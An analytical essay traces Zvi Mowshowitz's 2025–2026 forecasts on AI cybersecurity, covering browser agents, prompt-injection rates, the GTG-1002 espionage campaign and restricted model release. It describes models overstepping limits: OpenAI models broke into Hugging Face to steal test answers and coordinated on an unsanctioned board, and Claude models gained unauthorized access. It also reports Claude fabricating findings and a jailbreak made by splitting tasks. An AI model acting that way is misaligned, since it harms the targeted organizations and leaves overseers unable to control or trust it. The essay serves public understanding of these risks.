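Even so, he admitted in the Atlas review that he basically never tried to use Claude for Chrome as an agent. It had done some useful transcription and a bit of spreadsheet work for him, and had almost fixed the formatting of articles he had copied to Twitter. He found most other things easier to do himself, so he lost little by being cautious.

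### The end of Atlas

Atlas lasted less than a year. *OpenAI's AI Atlas Browser Discontinued After Less Than a Year* (Privacy Guides, 2026) quotes OpenAI's James Sun, who announced the shutdown on July 9, 2026. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (MacRumors, 2026) suggests that the idea of chatting with your browser had not proved very compelling.

OpenAI's help page, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, confirms the decision and gives August 9 as the date Atlas would stop working. OpenAI explains that it was moving browser agents into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, where it could build on what it had learned from Atlas. It doesn't cite prompt injection as a reason.

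The closure is therefore poor evidence for Mowshowitz's warning about injection. OpenAI dropped the browser but kept the agent, and the replacement can also log in to accounts. The closure fits a different argument in his review much better. He had asked why Atlas needed to be a browser, since an extension could do most of the same things, and concluded that OpenAI mainly wanted a share of the browser market and less dependence on Google. OpenAI now directs people who want help while browsing in Chrome to an extension or sidebar.

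### Claude for Chrome in 2026

In the same month, the security firm Manifold Security disclosed a flaw in Claude for Chrome, the product Mowshowitz had preferred. According to The Hacker News (2026), another extension in the same browser could impersonate the user and start one of nine preset tasks, including some that read the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google document. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, writes that any extension could do this, but The Hacker News says the extension must have permission to run scripts on Claude's website.

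By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. In the optional "Act without asking" mode, the task ran without approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high in the default mode and critical in the other. It had reported the problem in May, and The Hacker News independently examined the current version and found no fix as of July 14. After an earlier flaw, Anthropic had limited outside requests to the nine preset tasks, so the attacker could only choose one of those.

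The attack is closer to an ordinary software bug than to indirect prompt injection, as Manifold classed it, because the extension treated a request from other software as the user's own. It worked whichever Claude model the user had selected, so training a model to resist hostile text wouldn't have fixed it. The flaw is evidence against reading Mowshowitz's August remark to mean that an Anthropic browser agent was safe, but it is consistent with his October review, which warned that many things besides injection could go wrong. It also left users on the default settings depending on an approval box, a protection Miyamura expected people to click through.

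Anthropic's injection tests are more relevant to his argument. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, and still called the problem "far from" solved. On August 26, 2026, it moved the extension from beta to general availability under the name Claude in Chrome. Its announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, includes results from a harder test that used attacks from professional testers. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 with all safeguards running, and 0.3 percent succeeded against Fable 5.

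Opus 4.5's results are a reason for caution about those numbers. On the harder test, attacks against it succeeded 16.7 percent of the time, even with the best safeguards available in November 2025. The two tests differ in several ways, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, Opus 4.5 had looked nearly safe, then did much worse against stronger attacks nine months later, and the same could happen to Opus 5. Anthropic says prompt injection "remains a moving target".

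The August release also lets a classifier approve the agent's actions in place of the user, as in Claude Code's auto mode, and block those that don't match the user's request. If the classifier is reliable, users get back the time that Mowshowitz said they lost by watching the agent. It is less clear how much it would help against a flaw like Manifold's, where an attacker forges the request and the agent's actions may match it.

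## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign on November 13, 2025, and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers were using Claude Code themselves, so they needed a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection.

### What Anthropic reported

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. The group had targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

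Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers claimed to be employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests, and they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from studying a network to breaking into it and the choice of which data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The full report gives two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Even if Claude's shortest time is compared with the person's longest, Claude worked six times as long in both examples.

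The percentage is a rough estimate that Anthropic inferred from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, without defining a unit of work. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had claimed "thousands of requests per second". The corrected figure is thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second, which is still too fast for human hackers to match.

Anthropic admitted that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. Claude reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, so its view that attackers probably use other leading models the same way is an extrapolation.

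Despite these limits, Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. The company said it keeps releasing models that can do such things because defenders need the same abilities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data from the case.

### Mowshowitz's reading

Mowshowitz covered the disclosure later that month in *AI #143*, under the heading "AI Spy Versus AI Spy". He opened by presenting it as an answer to sceptics who had been asking, "Where are all the AI cybersecurity incidents?" He then quoted at length from Anthropic's summary, and also quoted Anthropic's Logan Graham, who had predicted around the summer that such a case would appear within 12 months. It appeared after three. Mowshowitz himself predicted that "this is going to happen a lot more over time."

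Mowshowitz asked what people should do about the campaign and left most of the answers to others. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance, listed the questions he would ask as a policymaker, starting with how many months the leading open models were behind Claude Code at cyberattacks. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell wanted to harden infrastructure while closed models still had a lead, before such attacks became easy to scale and almost impossible to monitor. Mowshowitz agreed and added that far more people needed to know how to do that work.

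Mowshowitz ended with two US senators, whom he introduced as "two actual policymakers" without further comment. Chris Murphy wrote that AI would "destroy us" sooner than people think unless regulation became a national priority. Richard Blumenthal argued that the disclosure was warning enough against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

### The dispute over the report

Some people didn't believe that Chinese spies would use an expensive American model while its developer was watching. Mowshowitz replied that they did, "because it was the best tool for the job". He thought an open model could have done the work, but not as well.

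In the same issue, he quoted Gavin Leech on why so few people outside China use Chinese models. Leech cited a US evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. If the attackers had cared most about avoiding refusals, DeepSeek would have been an easier choice than Claude. Leech also found that most Chinese models' scores dropped more on a newer mathematics test they were less likely to have seen in training. Both findings support Mowshowitz's answer but don't prove it. GTG-1002 may also have used other models without Anthropic being able to see it.

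Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, complained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as details of the attackers' tools and computers. Investigators who report on a break-in usually publish these so that other organizations can check whether the same group attacked them. Murray was not surprised by the story, because much of the work in an intrusion resembles programming. He also suggested that Claude's fabrications might explain why so few of the attacks succeeded.

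Mowshowitz didn't address the missing indicators in his discussion of the campaign. The objection is a good one, since outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for most of the details. Anthropic did share information with affected organizations, the authorities and industry partners, but this doesn't help a victim it failed to identify. The objection is a weaker reason to doubt that AI can do such work, and Murray himself wrote that AI-enabled attacks "are here to stay".

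Other critics pointed out that the attackers had relied on ordinary open-source tools, which defenders should be able to detect fairly easily. Tom Uren thought this criticism overlooked the new part, the framework that connected the tools to Claude. He thought the campaign looked more like a research project than a regular intelligence operation. His Lawfare article, *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (Uren, 2025), quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, who called building the framework the "hardest part of this entire system" and said it took a lot of human work. Klein thought that once the framework existed, one person could do the work of a team of about ten.

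Given Klein's account, the 80 to 90 percent figure is less impressive, because it appears to leave out the work of building the framework. An amateur with a Claude subscription couldn't have run this campaign. But a group only has to build a framework once, and may be able to connect it to another model later. Uren expected this kind of automation to suit attackers who can tolerate mistakes, such as ransomware gangs and states that hack widely. He thought it would help less against a single well-guarded target.

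### The forecast about open-weight models

Mowshowitz qualified his answer about the best tool with "for now". He expected closed American models to keep their lead, but he thought open models would reach "Claude's current level some time in 2026" and then surpass it, and he asked what would happen then.

Anthropic could stop GTG-1002 because the group's requests passed through Anthropic's systems, where investigators could notice a pattern and close the accounts. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer doesn't see the requests and can't take the copy back, and anyone with the skill can alter the model so that it no longer refuses.

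The most direct test of the forecast would be to give the same hacking tasks to the Claude of November 2025 and the open models of 2026. The available comparisons are less direct, but they favor Mowshowitz. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) wrote on July 1 that open-weight models were "only a few months behind" closed ones. If that is right, the best open models of mid-2026 were about as capable as closed models from early that year, which were already newer than the Claude that GTG-1002 used.

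By September, capable open models were also cheap to run. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, the programmer jyn (2026) warned that GLM 5.3-flash, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released the week before, could do dangerous hacking on hardware costing about $5,000 to $15,000. Z.ai's hosted version refuses harmful requests, but a group called DeAlignAI had already published a copy with the refusals removed. The group reported that this copy refused nothing on a standard test of harmful requests.

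In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in July, Thomas Ptacek thought that even an open-weight model from 2025 could break out of a test environment and hack into most networks if someone built the right software around it. If so, Mowshowitz's forecast was too cautious, and Uren was right to pay more attention to the framework than to the model.

Benchmark scores can make open models look better than they are. In October, Lambert (2026) asked in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* why a new Kimi model had received a mixed reaction despite "such incredible benchmarks". Still, the forecast fails only if open models end 2026 more than a year behind Claude, and Saxe puts the gap at much less. It has probably come true, although none of these comparisons measured a whole espionage campaign.

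### Claude Mythos and restricted release

While open models were catching up with the Claude of 2025, Anthropic built a model that was far better at hacking. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave this model, Claude Mythos Preview, to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other partners instead of releasing it to the public. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The goal was for the partners and these organizations to find and fix vulnerabilities before anyone else had a comparable model.

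In *Claude Mythos #2*, Mowshowitz called the restriction necessary and all the alternatives "vastly worse". He was most struck by Mythos's ability to turn a flaw into a working attack. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 found the flaw 14 percent of the time and exploited what it found less than 1 percent of the time. Mythos found the flaw 83 percent of the time and exploited what it found 72 percent of the time.

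Bruce Schneier, however, called the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier on Security, 2026). The security company Aisle reported that small open models could detect some of the flaws Mythos had found. Mowshowitz considered Aisle's work good but its headline misleading, because Aisle had shown the models the relevant code, and most of them raised so many false alarms that a wide search would have been useless. He challenged doubters to find new flaws as serious as those Mythos had found, on a similar budget. Mowshowitz, who admitted he was no security expert, trusted Anthropic's findings largely because its competitors had joined the project and major security firms vouched for them.

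Boaz Barak of OpenAI urged Anthropic to release Mythos, even if it had to refuse too many security requests. He thought developers learn much more about a model from general use, and that keeping models for internal use was risky. Mowshowitz replied, "no, obviously not". He wanted defenders to have enough of a head start to secure at least the major software.

He also quoted rough estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Greenblatt guessed that a hosted release in March, with hastily built safeguards, would have caused tens of billions of dollars in damage, and he expected hundreds of billions if anyone could have downloaded the model. Greenblatt had low confidence in these figures, but the gap between them gives some idea of how much damage a developer's control might prevent.

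A head start helps defenders most if code becomes permanently safe once a strong enough model has checked it. Mowshowitz considered this possibility, but he presumed that each new model would find deeper flaws, so software that Mythos had cleaned up might still have flaws that Mythos's successor could find. In a worse case, attackers would win unless defenders kept a large advantage in resources, because an attacker can concentrate on one weak point and has to succeed only once.

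He thought widely used software would do best in this race, since the richest companies depend on it and will protect it. He advised organizations with few resources to rely on such software, and assumed that anything they wrote themselves would fall to a serious attack. He quoted Nathan Calvin, who worried about hospitals and local governments that don't even install updates regularly.

Mowshowitz expected some wide access to Mythos within the year, "plausibly within a few months", and it came in two months. According to mythos.one, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on June 9 with safeguards against dangerous uses in cybersecurity and biology, and kept a less restricted version for Glasswing participants. Mowshowitz had predicted a timeline closer to two years than one for developers outside the leading American labs, so that forecast can't be judged until 2028.

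### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had reached some of its internal databases and service credentials. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The attack looked like the next step after GTG-1002, without the human approvals that campaign had involved.

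OpenAI explained in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident* that its own models, not spies, had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability, for which it had reduced their refusals. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, they broke in to cheat on the test by stealing the answers. Nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face, so there was no malicious user to ban.

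OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. On July 30, Anthropic reported three similar incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

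In a reaction to the investigation quoted by Platformer, Mowshowitz said readers would have dismissed the same story as "too on the nose" if someone had posted it as fiction. Around the start of September, he argued in *HuggingFace Attack Postmortem* that it was lucky the agents had attacked another company, because otherwise the public wouldn't have learned of the failures inside OpenAI. He supported mandatory outside investigations of such incidents. He still presumed that attackers would have the advantage over defenders, for the reason he had given in April. That month he was more optimistic about prompt injection, a much smaller problem because a developer can train its own model to resist it but can't repair everyone's software.

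The incident exposed a limit of restricted release, because a model that the public can't use still runs inside the company that made it. Barak had raised this risk in his argument for releasing Mythos, and Mowshowitz had written in April that "the biggest dangers will be with internal deployments." Restricting access gives defenders time against outside attackers, but it doesn't protect anyone when a developer loses control of its own tests.

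### The case for giving defenders the best models

AI also helped with the defense. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the intrusion and that the company used language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

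Saxe argues more broadly that restrictions make people less safe. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. Defenders may also gain more from AI, because skilled attackers can already get into any organization they want. Saxe would therefore make the strongest hacking abilities widely available in hosted models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He also wants American labs to release open-weight models more aggressively.

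He assumes that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models whose developers monitor and block them. GTG-1002 did, although other attackers may have learned from the bans to be more careful. His stronger point is that restricting closed models delays attackers only until open models catch up. Mowshowitz could accept this and still want the delay, since developers had patched less than 1 percent of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found when he wrote about it in April.

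Mowshowitz and Saxe agree that defenders should already be using the best models they can get. They differ mainly over whether defenders need those models first and over open weights, where nobody can correct a mistake by closing accounts.

The events of October 2026 gave both sides some support. Several groups using GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The plan was to distribute the fix before announcing the flaws, but the news got out more than six hours early. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that people were calling the wave of such disclosures "Black October". As Saxe would expect, defenders with a strong model found the PHP flaws and prepared a fix. But attackers could use the announcement against sites that were slow to install the fix, the kind of defender Mowshowitz and Calvin had worried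 about.

Mowshowitz took the title of *The Hackening* (2026) from a conference the week before, where many people predicted that AI would make the internet severely hostile within six to twelve months. He advised readers to improve their security and make some basic preparations for disruption as an easy precaution, but not to panic or cancel their travel plans.
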